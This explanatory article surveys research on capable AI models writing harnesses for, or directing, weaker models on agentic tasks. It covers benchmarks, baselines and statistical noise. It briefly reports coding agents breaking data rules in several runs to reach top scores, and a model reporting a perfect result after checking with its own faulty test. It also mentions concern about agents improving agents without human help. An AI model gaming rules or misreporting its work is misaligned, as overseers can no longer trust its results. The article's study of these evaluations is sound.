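# Can capable AI models build harnesses for weaker models, or direct them, on agentic tasks?

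## What does it mean for one model to improve another without training it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. On its own, the model can only produce text, so to get work done on a computer, people run it inside a second program called a harness (many authors write "scaffold"). The harness gives the model its task, carries out the commands it writes, returns the output and decides when to stop. It consists of the prompts, the tools the model may call, any memory kept between steps, any checks on the work, and the control logic that connects them. An agentic task takes many steps, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

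A model's success on an agentic task depends on its weights and its harness. Changing the weights requires training, but a harness is only text and code, which capable models can write. A strong model can therefore help a weaker one without training it, either by writing it a better harness or by telling it what to do while it works.

### A small example

Suppose a weak model gets a terminal, a folder of server logs and an instruction to write a script that counts the errors per day and saves the totals in a file. The model writes the script, reads it through without finding a mistake and reports that it has finished, but never runs the script. The harness ends the run. A hidden test then finds no file of totals, because the script has the name of the log folder slightly wrong.

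With one rule changed, the harness runs the script once the model signals that it has finished, then sends back whatever the terminal prints. The model reads the error message, corrects the folder name and passes. Its weights have not changed, and it could have fixed the bug the first time if it had seen it.

Something close to this happened at LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the most common failure of the company's coding agent was to write a solution, reread the code, and stop. The engineers added instructions about testing and a hook that intercepts the agent before it finishes and tells it to check its work against the task. They also gave it a map of its working directory, warnings about time, and a detector for repetitive editing, and changed how its reasoning effort was allocated.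 With the model unchanged, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the engineers changed so many things at once that the contribution of the exit check is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that a bare reminder helps little. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a harness that prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes. Kimi K3 received this prompt on 54 of 63 tasks, but the prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs the researchers read. On one task, Kimi spent seven more turns rechecking its work with a faulty test it had written, and again reported a perfect result. A failure reported in a usable form did help. In one pair of runs, Kimi issued an image-editing command that hung. One harness stopped the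 command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi worked out the cause and passed. The other harness had no time limit on commands, so Kimi received no output until the deadline. In the example of the logs, then, the new rule probably helps mainly because something runs the script.

Stopping early is common enough to be worth fixing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives partial credit on long tasks, seven different models quit the same task with between 80% and 87% of the credit and about twenty minutes left. But weak models have other problems too. *CLI-Universe* (2026) sorted failed terminal runs by their main cause and found that the strongest models failed mostly at checking their work. For a 32-billion-parameter model, checking accounted for 27% of failures, while trouble carrying out the task, such as repeating the same operation, accounted for 44%. A harness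 that only enforced checks would not address this larger group of failures.

### The building loop

In tests that follow this pattern, the strong model is the builder and the weak one is the target. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is fairly typical. The builder gets a sealed-off computer, written instructions, a specification its harness must fit, a quota of model calls and a time limit of 12 or 24 hours, depending on the kind of task. It can also test its work on a validation set, which consists of practice tasks whose answers are kept on a separate machine.

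The builder first reads the instructions and works out what the target will face. It then writes a harness, or revises a simple one that the testers supply, called the seed harness. It submits this to an evaluation service, which runs the target inside the harness on the validation set and reports which tasks passed. The builder then tries to work out why the other tasks failed. In the log example, it might notice several failures in which the target never executed its own script, guess that the target is stopping too soon, and add the rule about running the script. It tests the change, keeps or drops it, and repeats the process until time or money runs out. The version it leaves at the end is its submission.

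The scored test starts only after that, on a held-out test set that the builder has never seen. Lu and colleagues write the problem as a constrained optimisation: find the harness *H* that maximises Score(*H*, *T*), where *T* is the held-out set, subject to limits on time and spending both while the builder works and while the finished harness runs. The builder cannot compute that score, so it has to rely on the validation score, which a harness can raise by fitting the quirks of the validation tasks. The main result is usually the uplift, the target's score with the built harness minus its score without it, though tests differ in what they compare the built harness with.

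How much the builder learns from a failure also varies. Lu and colleagues' service returns little beyond a right-or-wrong result for each problem. Trivedy's team had agents read complete records of the failed runs and propose changes based on them. A person could then check for changes that helped one task but hurt others.

### Directing instead of building

A builder finishes the harness before the scored tasks begin. It cannot step in when something unforeseen comes up, so any help it gives the target has to be in the harness already. In run-time orchestration, the strong model works during the task itself. It reads the task, splits it up, assigns the pieces to weaker models, checks what they return and decides what happens next. If the logs showed that the weak model had not run its script, the strong model could tell it to. This is more flexible, but the strong model has to run on every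 task, and its instructions may contain so much of the solution that the weaker model has little left to work out.

In self-orchestration, a model directs copies of itself or writes the control logic it will run under, so no weaker model is involved. Because the copies have the same knowledge as the original, any gain has to come from how the work is organised, such as making parallel attempts, having a separate copy review a draft, or using a shorter context for each piece.

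None of these changes the model's weights, but distillation does. The strong model produces answers, or whole records of solved tasks, and a training run adjusts the weak model's weights until it produces similar ones. A distilled model would run its script because it was trained to, without a rule forcing it. Distillation requires access to the weights and the hardware to train them, whereas a harness is a set of files that anyone can read, edit or delete. The benefit of a harness disappears when the weak model runs outside it, but what a model learns in training does not always transfer to another harness either. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another. Lu and colleagues describe their challenge for harness builders as the counterpart of PostTrainBench, which scores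 agents on how well they train a model further.

### Where the idea came from

The first methods of this kind changed only the wording of the prompt. In prompt optimisation methods such as PromptBreeder, a model proposes new versions of a prompt, a program scores them on examples, and the next round of versions is based on the better ones. The steps around the prompt stay as a person designed them, so rewording can't add a missing tool or a second attempt.

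*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) removed that limit by letting the model write the whole agent as code. The search keeps an archive of agents and their scores, which starts with standard human designs such as asking the model to reason before it answers. In each round, the builder model reads the archive, describes a new idea, implements it, and reviews it twice for novelty. The new agent then runs on validation data and joins the archive with its score. If it crashes, the builder can try up to five times to repair it. In the main demonstration, on small visual puzzles, the search ran for 25 rounds, with GPT-4 as the builder and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the target. The weaker target was chosen to save compute, but it made this an early case of a strong model building for a weak one.

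The discovered agents beat the hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading-comprehension test and 14.4 on a mathematics test. However, the tests were mostly questions with a single answer, and the human designs were general recipes that nobody had tuned to the task. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarizes the method as sampling a design, evaluating it and adding it to the archive, and lists several successors that work the same way. More recent systems, such as Meta-Harness, apply the method to full agent harnesses.

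Also in 2024, a group of safety researchers proposed a benchmark for this skill. One agent would modify another and be scored on how much the second improved on existing tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning work. The evaluation organisation METR already had a few tasks of this sort, but they were simple (for example, counting the files in a directory that concern machine learning) and scored in coarse steps. The researchers wanted higher stakes, a continuous scale and a wider range of tasks.

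Its first reason was the risk that an agent that can improve agents might speed up AI research, or improve itself without human help. Its second was that a better harness takes far less computing power to develop than a better model, so it is easy to copy and hard to regulate. Such a harness might suddenly make models that are already public more capable than anyone had judged them to be at release, so it would be better to find these gains beforehand. In a pilot, an agent running on GPT-4o wrote prompts that got a small text classifier to 40% and 44% accuracy, compared with 0% and 24% for two naive human prompts. The researchers had told the agent which function to change and which script to run.

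### How much does the harness matter?

The argument about surprise and the practice of building harnesses both depend on the assumption that a harness can change the score substantially. Researchers disagree about whether it can.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. Token use differed much more. One harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per solved task as another, Goose. OpenCode took only slightly more turns but used many more tokens in each. Some of the gap may be due to accounting, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes, because the harnesses report their totals differently.

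The small differences in pass rate also warrant some caution. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, and for one of the pairs the 95% interval ran from 12 points worse to 8 points better. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and written playbook of skills. This makes sense for isolating the effect of the rest of the harness, but prompts and playbooks are a good part of what a harness builder would write.

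Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report a much larger figure. They analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses and records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They also found that harnesses explain more of the variation in accuracy than models do, after controlling for price and benchmark. But expensive models tend to be better, so controlling for price probably understates the model's contribution. Nearly every comparison also uses the same general-purpose harness as its baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a worse baseline would have made the alternatives look even better.

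Large effects on accuracy do turn up elsewhere. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had agents reproduce scientific results from published code. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and 51.3% in a harness called CORE-Agent, where it more often tried to read answers off images of charts. CORE-Agent was no dud: Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on 63 hard command-line tasks:

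| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Each entry is based on one counted run per task, so some of the spread is luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap.

Some of the most dramatic improvements come from fixing a faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the same model in the same harness resolved 19.3% of 350 software issues with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal connection, the grader could not apply 69% of the submitted changes to the code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) offers a possible explanation, as an intuition, not a measured law. An agent without a working loop and tools achieves nothing, the first few sound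 components raise success steeply, and later ones add little. Two good harnesses would then perform about equally, but a good one would far outperform a bad one.

On the flat part of the curve, noise can easily look like a harness effect. Liu and Han ran seven models in three finished harnesses on software-repair tasks, then repeated the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run with the same harness. Most of the differences between harnesses that they could measure reliably were within 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

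Most attempts to divide the credit between model and harness give more to the model. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results on the same kind of task, using only models and harnesses that appear in several combinations. It attributed 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the particular pairing. With only ten models and ten harnesses, the plausible range for the harness is 2% to 39%. Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues the reverse, but it relies on examples gathered from other people's work, a method that tends to find large effects rather than typical ones.

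Weak models seem to gain more from a harness than these averages suggest. On tasks that require reasoning over very long texts, *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compared each model on its own with the same model in its best harness. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, and the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol from 60% to 68%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that gains shrink as models get stronger, though a model can be too weak to use an elaborate harness. However, across the 432 runs in *It's Not the Capability* (2026), sensitivity to the harness did not fall steadily as capability rose, and a 2-billion-parameter model was as stable across harnesses as much larger ones.

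A builder that starts with a crude seed harness and a weak target therefore probably has the most room for improvement. One that starts with a good harness may have only a few points left to gain, and a difference that small is hard to detect. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and that detecting a five-point difference 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks.

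## What counts as success in these tests?

A detectable gain may still matter little, depending on the baseline. A weaker model may do better with a built harness than it does alone, but still worse than it would with a harness written by an engineer, or if it were allowed to try each task several times. Some of the disagreement over whether builders succeed arises because testers use different baselines.

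### The problem as a formula

With *M* for the target, *H* for a harness and *T* for the held-out test set, the objective that Lu and colleagues set their builders becomes:

*H*\* = argmax over *H* of Score(*M*, *H*, *T*), within set limits on time and model calls

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, so *H*\* is the best harness the rules allow. *H* can be any program that fits the interface the testers specify.

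The score is an average over tasks and over runs of each task, since a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected reward over the tasks that might come up and the runs the same model might produce on each. A real test has a limited number of tasks and runs, so its result only estimates this expected reward.

Because *T* is hidden, the builder's practical problem, as Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, write it, uses the validation set *V* instead:

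*Ĥ* = argmax over the harnesses tried so far of Score(*M*, *H*, *V*)

So the builder may fail because it never writes a good harness, or because it writes one but submits another that happened to score higher on validation. In Qian and colleagues' study, the builders wrote harnesses for questions about what characters in a story know and want. These are not agentic tasks, but the protocol is the same. Validation guided the builders well, since the best validation score in a run correlated closely with the test score (0.96) and exceeded it by only 2.1 points on average. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs. That could be overfitting, or the two sets of tasks may have differed.

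Some researchers score a harness on the same tasks they used to develop it. Lee and colleagues did this with the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They argue that splitting such a small benchmark would leave the builder too few tasks to learn from, and they checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that such a score reflects both better design and adaptation to those 89 tasks. They divided version 2.1 of the benchmark into 45 tasks for revising the harness, 10 for choosing among versions and 34 for the final score. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) also uses separate tasks for these three purposes. Splitting the tasks is the sounder method, but Lee and colleagues' concern about size is reasonable. With only 10 tasks for choosing among versions, one lucky pass raises a version's score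 by ten percentage points.

### Design choices that move the score

The meaning of a result depends heavily on what the builder starts with. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builder gets an interface but no working harness, so a score of zero may only mean that its program crashed. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supplies a seed harness with a command-line tool and a way to submit an answer. Lee and colleagues started from two strong public harnesses, and their search with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.4%, 1.7 points above the better of the two. The same model scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the reported gain would have been 18.4 points if the search had started there and ended at the same harness.

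Results also depend on the feedback the builder gets. Lee and colleagues varied what the builder could read about its earlier attempts at a text-classification harness. With only code and scores, its median harness reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding model-written summaries made almost no difference (34.9%), while full records of the runs raised the median to 50.0%. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the builder learns only which problems it got right, so a poor result there is weaker evidence that it can't build harnesses than it would be if the builder could read full records.

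Validation sets range from 60 mathematics problems to 732 programming problems within the Meta-Agent Challenge alone. A larger set gives more reliable guidance, but each trial takes longer and uses more of the budget. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) tries to reduce this burden by running each new harness on a sample of the validation tasks and estimating the full score from the results.

The choice of target model can more than double the measured gain. With the same five builders, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini's score rose 26.2 points, from 48.8% to 75.0%, while the score of the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash rose 11.0 points, from 76.1% to 87.1%.

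Finally, testers have to decide how much compute the finished harness may use. Without a limit, a builder can raise the score by having the harness call the target ten times per task and take a vote. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that held-out tasks do not expose this, because the extra calls help on those tasks as well. Held-out tasks also do not expose knowledge of the benchmark that a strong builder writes into the harness. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the gains on test tasks were nearly as large as on the search tasks, and the analysis traced part of the effect to such knowledge. Someone who only wants the household tasks done might not mind, but the gain is much weaker evidence that the builder can engineer a harness for something new.

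### One harness, several verdicts

In an invented example, a target model passes 30% of the test tasks alone and 45% with the AI-built harness. It passes 50% with a human-built harness, and 48% when it makes several attempts at each task and a check picks the best. A strong model working alone passes 70%.

| Criterion | What to compare | Verdict in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Built harness with target alone | 45 − 30 = 15 points: success |
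| Share of the human gap | Uplift with the human-built harness's uplift | 15 ÷ 20 = 75%: close, but no match |
| Stronger model | Built harness with the strong model alone | 45 against 70: clear failure |
| Matched budget | Built harness with extra attempts at equal cost | 45 against 48: narrow failure |
| Transfer | Gain on new tasks, or with a new target | Unknown |
| Consistency | Results when the builder starts over | Unknown |
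| Cost | Price of building and of running | Unknown |

Uplift is the easiest criterion to meet, particularly from a crude seed. The share of the human gap closed accounts for how much room the target had to improve. Qian and colleagues' two targets gained very different amounts, but the builders closed roughly 60% of the gap in both cases, measured against a human-built harness that scored about 94% with either target. The share becomes meaningless when the human-built harness barely beats the target alone, because the divisor is then close to zero. It also depends on which human-built harness the testers pick. The Meta-Agent Challenge used two on the same software tasks with the same target, and they scored 63.7% and 54.4%, so a builder that reached 60% would beat only one of them.

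A harness can also pass a test that the invented one fails. The best harness in Qian and colleagues' study raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 91.2%. That is far above the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored alone, but below the 93.9% of the human-built harness. GPT-5.4 had only a plain prompt, though, and a good harness would probably have raised its score too. A weaker model that scores below a stronger one can also be worth using if it is much cheaper to run.

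### Extra attempts and the price of building

The matched-budget criterion needs the most care. Wang and colleagues use two simple rivals to harness building. In parallel sampling, the target makes *k* separate attempts in an unchanged harness and one of them becomes the answer. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the one before. They report two measures:

pass@1 = the share of all attempts that succeed

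pass@*k* = the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds

The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 depends on how the target's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose pass@1 is 30%. If the target always passes the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest, pass@5 is also 30%. If each attempt at any task has a 30% chance of passing, pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Extra attempts raise the score only on tasks that the target passes some of the time.

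Extra attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the successful one. In the invented example, the 48% could not be reached in ordinary use if the successful attempts were identified with the benchmark's hidden test. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the comparison twice, once with the tests available to every method and once with the model judging its own attempts. On terminal tasks, harness evolution did worse than extra attempts both times.

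Matching budgets in this way may be unfair to the builder, because extra attempts cost money on every task, whereas a finished harness can be reused on any number of tasks. In Evo-Bench, the most expensive builder cost over $500 per run and the cheapest less than a dollar. Spread over the benchmark's 448 test tasks, $500 is more than a dollar per task, but over 50,000 tasks it is one cent. It therefore makes sense to report the costs of building and running a harness separately, as *MESH-Harness* (2026) does by giving one total for running the finished harness and another that includes the search.

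Comparisons between building methods need the same care. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) lists search budgets for several methods on the same 30 training tasks, including one that allowed 4,800 runs of the target and another that allowed 660. Run and token counts can still be misleading about cost. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) puts the list price of one job at $0.08 in one harness and $1.86 in another, with the same model. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider could reuse from its cache.

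### Does the gain last?

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark are a mild test of transfer. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) uses a harder one, optimising a harness on one group of tasks and then introducing a second. GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts, made strong gains in the first phase, but they carried over weakly or turned negative in the second. Lee and colleagues' text-classification harness transferred better. It averaged 73.1% on nine datasets not used in the search, against 70.2% for the best human-designed harness in the comparison.

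Transfer to a new target can mean putting a different model into the finished harness or repeating the whole building process for that model. Huang and colleagues repeated the building process, which tests the builder more than it tests any one harness. Lee and colleagues put five models, four of which had played no part in the search for the harness, into a finished harness that looks up solved mathematics problems. Scores rose by an average of 4.7 points, but ordinary keyword search provided most of that gain, and the new harness beat it by only 1.3 points.

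A consistent builder produces harnesses that score about the same each time it starts from scratch. An average of 45% could come from three harnesses that each score 45%, or from three that score 60%, 45% and 30%, the last of which is useless. Qian and colleagues ran each combination three times. The standard deviation averaged 3.6 points, but the largest gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 20 points. The largest spreads came from builders that wrote fixed rules to answer the questions, where one logical error could make hundreds of answers wrong. Evo-Bench ran each builder only once, so small differences in its rankings deserve little weight.

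The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of harness and model 52 times each. A comparison based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and they estimate that a reliable ranking would take 39 to 113 runs of each. But keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program. A company that needs one good harness can therefore build a few and keep the best, while a researcher who wants to rank builders needs far more runs. Both should check for cheating first, because ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores.

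### How much of a difference is noise?

If a harness passes a share *p* of *N* tasks, the standard error of that score, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a score of 40% on 89 tasks, this is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 89), or about 5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true score could plausibly be from 30% to 50%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference between two scores as √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²), which is about 7 points if each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

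With 89 tasks, the 15-point uplift in the invented example is about two standard errors, just enough to take seriously. The 3-point loss to extra attempts is less than half a standard error and could easily be luck. A 3-point difference would need roughly 2,200 tasks to reach two standard errors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results task by task. This reduces the standard error here because both methods tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. Suppose extra attempts passed 43 of the 89 tasks and the built harness passed 40, with different results on only 13 tasks. The task-by-task comparison would cut the standard error of the difference from over 7 percentage points to about 4. It requires no extra runs, but the gap of about 3 points would still be too small to show which method is better.

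Repeated runs average out the considerable random variation in the target's scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model in the same harness gained 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when the engineers removed the resource limits. Anthropic suggests distrusting leads of under 3 points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits by the same method.

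Noise in the scores also misleads the builder during its search. If it tries ten equally good harnesses, and each validation score has an independent error of 5 points, the best-looking one will on average seem nearly 8 points better than it is. The effect is smaller in practice because every harness is tested on the same tasks, so the errors are partly shared. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a worse case, in which a change lowers the true score by one point, the measurement has an error of one point, and the builder keeps any change that appears to help. When the builder keeps this change, the measurement is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the loss looks like a gain of about half a point. A fresh test set will give an unbiased score for the final harness, but it won't remove the harmful change.

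## Can a capable model build a working agent around a weaker one from scratch?

Small measurement errors matter less when a model builds an agent from scratch, because a harness that crashes can score zero. The Meta-Agent Challenge, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, tests building from scratch. In the project's repository, they call it the first benchmark in which coding agents build agents. An earlier workshop paper, *Auto-Enhance*, had already tested whether agents could repair and adjust other agents, so the challenge is new mainly because the builder starts with nothing.

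### What the builder gets

The challenge reuses existing benchmarks in five domains. The target answers questions or writes short programs in the first three, and does agentic tasks in the last two.

| Domain | Validation set | Held-out test set | Target | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 AIME problems, 2022–2023 | 60 AIME problems, 2024–2025 | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| Science | 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
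| Competitive programming | 732 LiveCodeBench problems | 323 other LiveCodeBench problems | Qwen3-8B | 12 hours |
| Software repair | 250 SWE-Bench Verified issues | 250 other SWE-Bench Verified issues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |
| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench Pro | 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 hours |

AIME is a school mathematics competition, and the two science sets contain expert-level multiple-choice questions. For science and terminal work, the practice and test tasks come from different benchmarks, so a builder gains little by fitting its harness closely to the practice tasks.

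The builder has to deliver a Python program with one required function, which takes a list of problems and a time limit and returns an answer to each problem. The function may send the target a single prompt, or run a long pipeline with tools and repeated attempts. In the reasoning domains, Qwen3-8B runs on a single A100 graphics processor, which limits how many attempts fit into the time.

The builder's instructions for mathematics include advice to ask for step-by-step reasoning, generate several solutions and take a vote, and check a solution before revising it. They also refer the builder to the target's documentation and advise it to start simple and measure every change. A builder that ends up with a voting scheme may therefore have taken the idea from its instructions.

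The builder works in one container, an isolated software environment. A second container holds the answers, runs the submitted program and counts the program's calls to the target against the quota. The test set stays locked until development ends, when a script with the key enters the builder's container and starts the final evaluation.

Lu and colleagues tested seven builders in each reasoning domain and nine in each agentic domain. They ran each of the 39 pairings of builder and domain three times, for 117 runs in total. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used their makers' own coding tools, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code.

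### Five wins in 39

In 5 of the 39 pairings, the builder's average score was higher than the human baseline's, mostly by a small margin. The table lists these five, then the closest result on software repair, with the individual runs in ascending order.

| Builder and domain | Builder's runs (%) | Human baseline's runs (%) | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, terminal tasks | 36.0, 39.3, 42.7 | 31.5, 31.5, 34.8 | +6.7 |
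| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 76.7, 78.3, 80.0 | 70.0, 75.0, 75.0 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, terminal tasks | 31.5, 34.8, 37.1 | 31.5, 31.5, 34.8 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mathematics | 68.3, 76.7, 78.3 | 70.0, 75.0, 75.0 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, competitive programming | 50.8, 57.9, 58.5 | 54.5, 55.4, 56.6 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, software repair | 53.6, 64.0, 65.2 | 61.6, 62.4, 67.2 | −2.8 |

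The last three wins are well within the spread between runs. Opus 4.6's lead is less than one problem out of 60 in mathematics and less than one out of 323 in programming. Only Opus 4.7 on the terminal and Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics had all three runs beat the baseline's best run. A builder only as good as the baseline would do this by chance about one time in twenty, so two such results among 39 comparisons would be unremarkable if most builders were close to the baseline. Most were far below it, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Opus 4.7's average lead on the terminal, 39.3% against 32.6%, is still only six tasks.

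The narrow loss on software repair isn't conclusive either. Opus 4.7's harnesses averaged 60.9%, against 63.7% for the human baseline, Terminus-2. That is a difference of seven tasks out of 250, and two of the three harnesses beat the baseline's average. Terminus-2 is also the stronger of two established harnesses. If Lu and colleagues had used the other, OpenHands, as the baseline in the agentic domains, Opus 4.7 would have won in both, and the total number of wins would have been seven.

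The "human baseline" appears to be much weaker in the reasoning domains. Lu and colleagues describe only one baseline that fits these domains, the Naive Agent. It is a minimal program that uses a standard evaluation prompt without any optimisation, and they call it a lower bound on what a simple program can achieve. So the three wins in mathematics and programming are probably wins over plain prompting, and don't show that a builder can match an expert's work. The losses also look worse, because in 18 of the 21 reasoning pairings the builder had up to 12 hours and on average delivered something worse than a plain prompt.

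Builders may struggle partly because plain prompting leaves little room for improvement on such questions. In VeRO, a test by Scale Labs, coding agents revised other agents in 105 runs. The best set-ups gained roughly 8–9% on average over the baseline on three benchmarks that rely on tools, but almost nothing on GPQA and MATH, which mostly require reasoning. Limited room for improvement would explain why builders fail to beat a plain prompt, but not why they fall far below it. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 2.7% in competitive programming, where the baseline scored 55.5%. Losses of this size more likely come from programs that malfunction. Builders can also succeed on some reasoning questions, as Qian and colleagues found gains across the board on questions about what characters know and want, where a harness can do part of the reasoning in code.

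The wins may also reflect unequal computation. *Doc2Harness* (2026) points out that the target's score can't show whether a gain comes from a better harness or from extra search while the harness runs. The quotas in the Meta-Agent Challenge limit that search but don't equalise it. This matters for Sonnet 4.6's win in mathematics, because the best reasoning harnesses sampled several answers per problem and the Naive Agent presumably gives one. In the agentic domains, Lu and colleagues report no score for Haiku 4.5 in a minimal loop, so the results compare the builders with engineers but don't show how much the builders' harnesses raised Haiku's score.

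### The same builder, three different harnesses

In a third of the pairings, scores had a standard deviation above 10 percentage points across the three runs, while the largest standard deviation for any human baseline was 5.3 points. Kimi-K2.5's mathematics harnesses scored 3.3%, 31.7% and 70.0%, and GPT-5.4's software-repair harnesses scored 6.8%, 16.8% and 50.0%.

The comparison with the human baselines is a little unfair. The builders made a new harness for each run, while the human-built harnesses stayed the same, so the spread for the human-built ones reflects only the randomness of running them. Harnesses from different engineers would also vary in quality, as the 9-point gap between Terminus-2 and OpenHands on software repair suggests. Even so, giving a builder only one attempt carries considerable risk.

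The instability also varies by domain. Of the 13 pairings with a standard deviation above 10 points, six are on software repair and none are on terminal tasks. One reason may be that low scores have less room to vary, and no harness scored above 42.7% on terminal tasks.

Building several harnesses and keeping the best would help here too. In every domain, at least one builder's best run beat the human baseline's average, including on GPQA, where Opus 4.6 once reached 61.6% against 59.7%. This comparison overstates the benefit because it picks the winner by test score, and because the baseline's best run was higher in two of the domains. A user would have to choose by validation score, which should easily rule out a harness like the one from Kimi that scored 3.3%, but might not rule out one that works in validation and then runs out of time on the test.

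### What separated good runs from bad ones

Lu and colleagues found that high scores were most clearly associated with the total time spent building and the average interval between calls to the evaluation service. The number of calls mattered surprisingly little. They conclude that successful builders think longer between tests and use the service sparingly.

That may be right, but the analysis adjusts for differences between domains, not between builders. Opus 4.6 used all its time in 13 of 15 runs, while the two OpenAI models almost always stopped early and scored poorly. Longer runs could therefore go with better harnesses because stronger models run longer, not only because the extra time helps. A long interval might also mean only that the harness was slow to evaluate. On terminal tasks, Opus 4.7 scored much higher than Opus 4.6 with 46% less time and 23% fewer turns.

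The best harnesses were fairly simple. In the reasoning domains, they sampled several answers from the target in parallel and took a majority vote. They also varied the prompts so that the target would not make the same mistake every time, let it run code, and adjusted the number of attempts to the time left. None of the top harnesses used tree search (exploring many partial solutions and extending the promising ones) or divided the work between a planner and several workers.

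In the agentic domains, the best harnesses ran the target in a simple loop with a few tools. Opus 4.7's best software-repair harness, which scored 65.2%, first searches the code for functions and classes named in the bug report, so the target starts with some relevant material. It blocks edits to test files. When the target says it has finished, the harness checks whether the change is empty or contains syntax errors, and reports any problem to the target. Like the rule in the server-log example, this check gives the target an actual failure to respond to.

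Opus 4.7's best terminal harness, which scored 42.7%, uses a softer check that prompts Haiku once to confirm that every requirement is met. It also has a tool for writing files exactly as given, which avoids errors with special characters, and it shortens the message history when it grows too long. The harness also turns on Haiku's extended thinking, with a budget of 2,048 tokens. Extended thinking gives Haiku more computation rather than better software, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from it.

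Weak builders often settled on a minimal program and stopped improving it. Others committed early to a poor design and spent their remaining time fixing small errors in it instead of replacing it. Builders also rarely checked how much time they had left, and often ran out.

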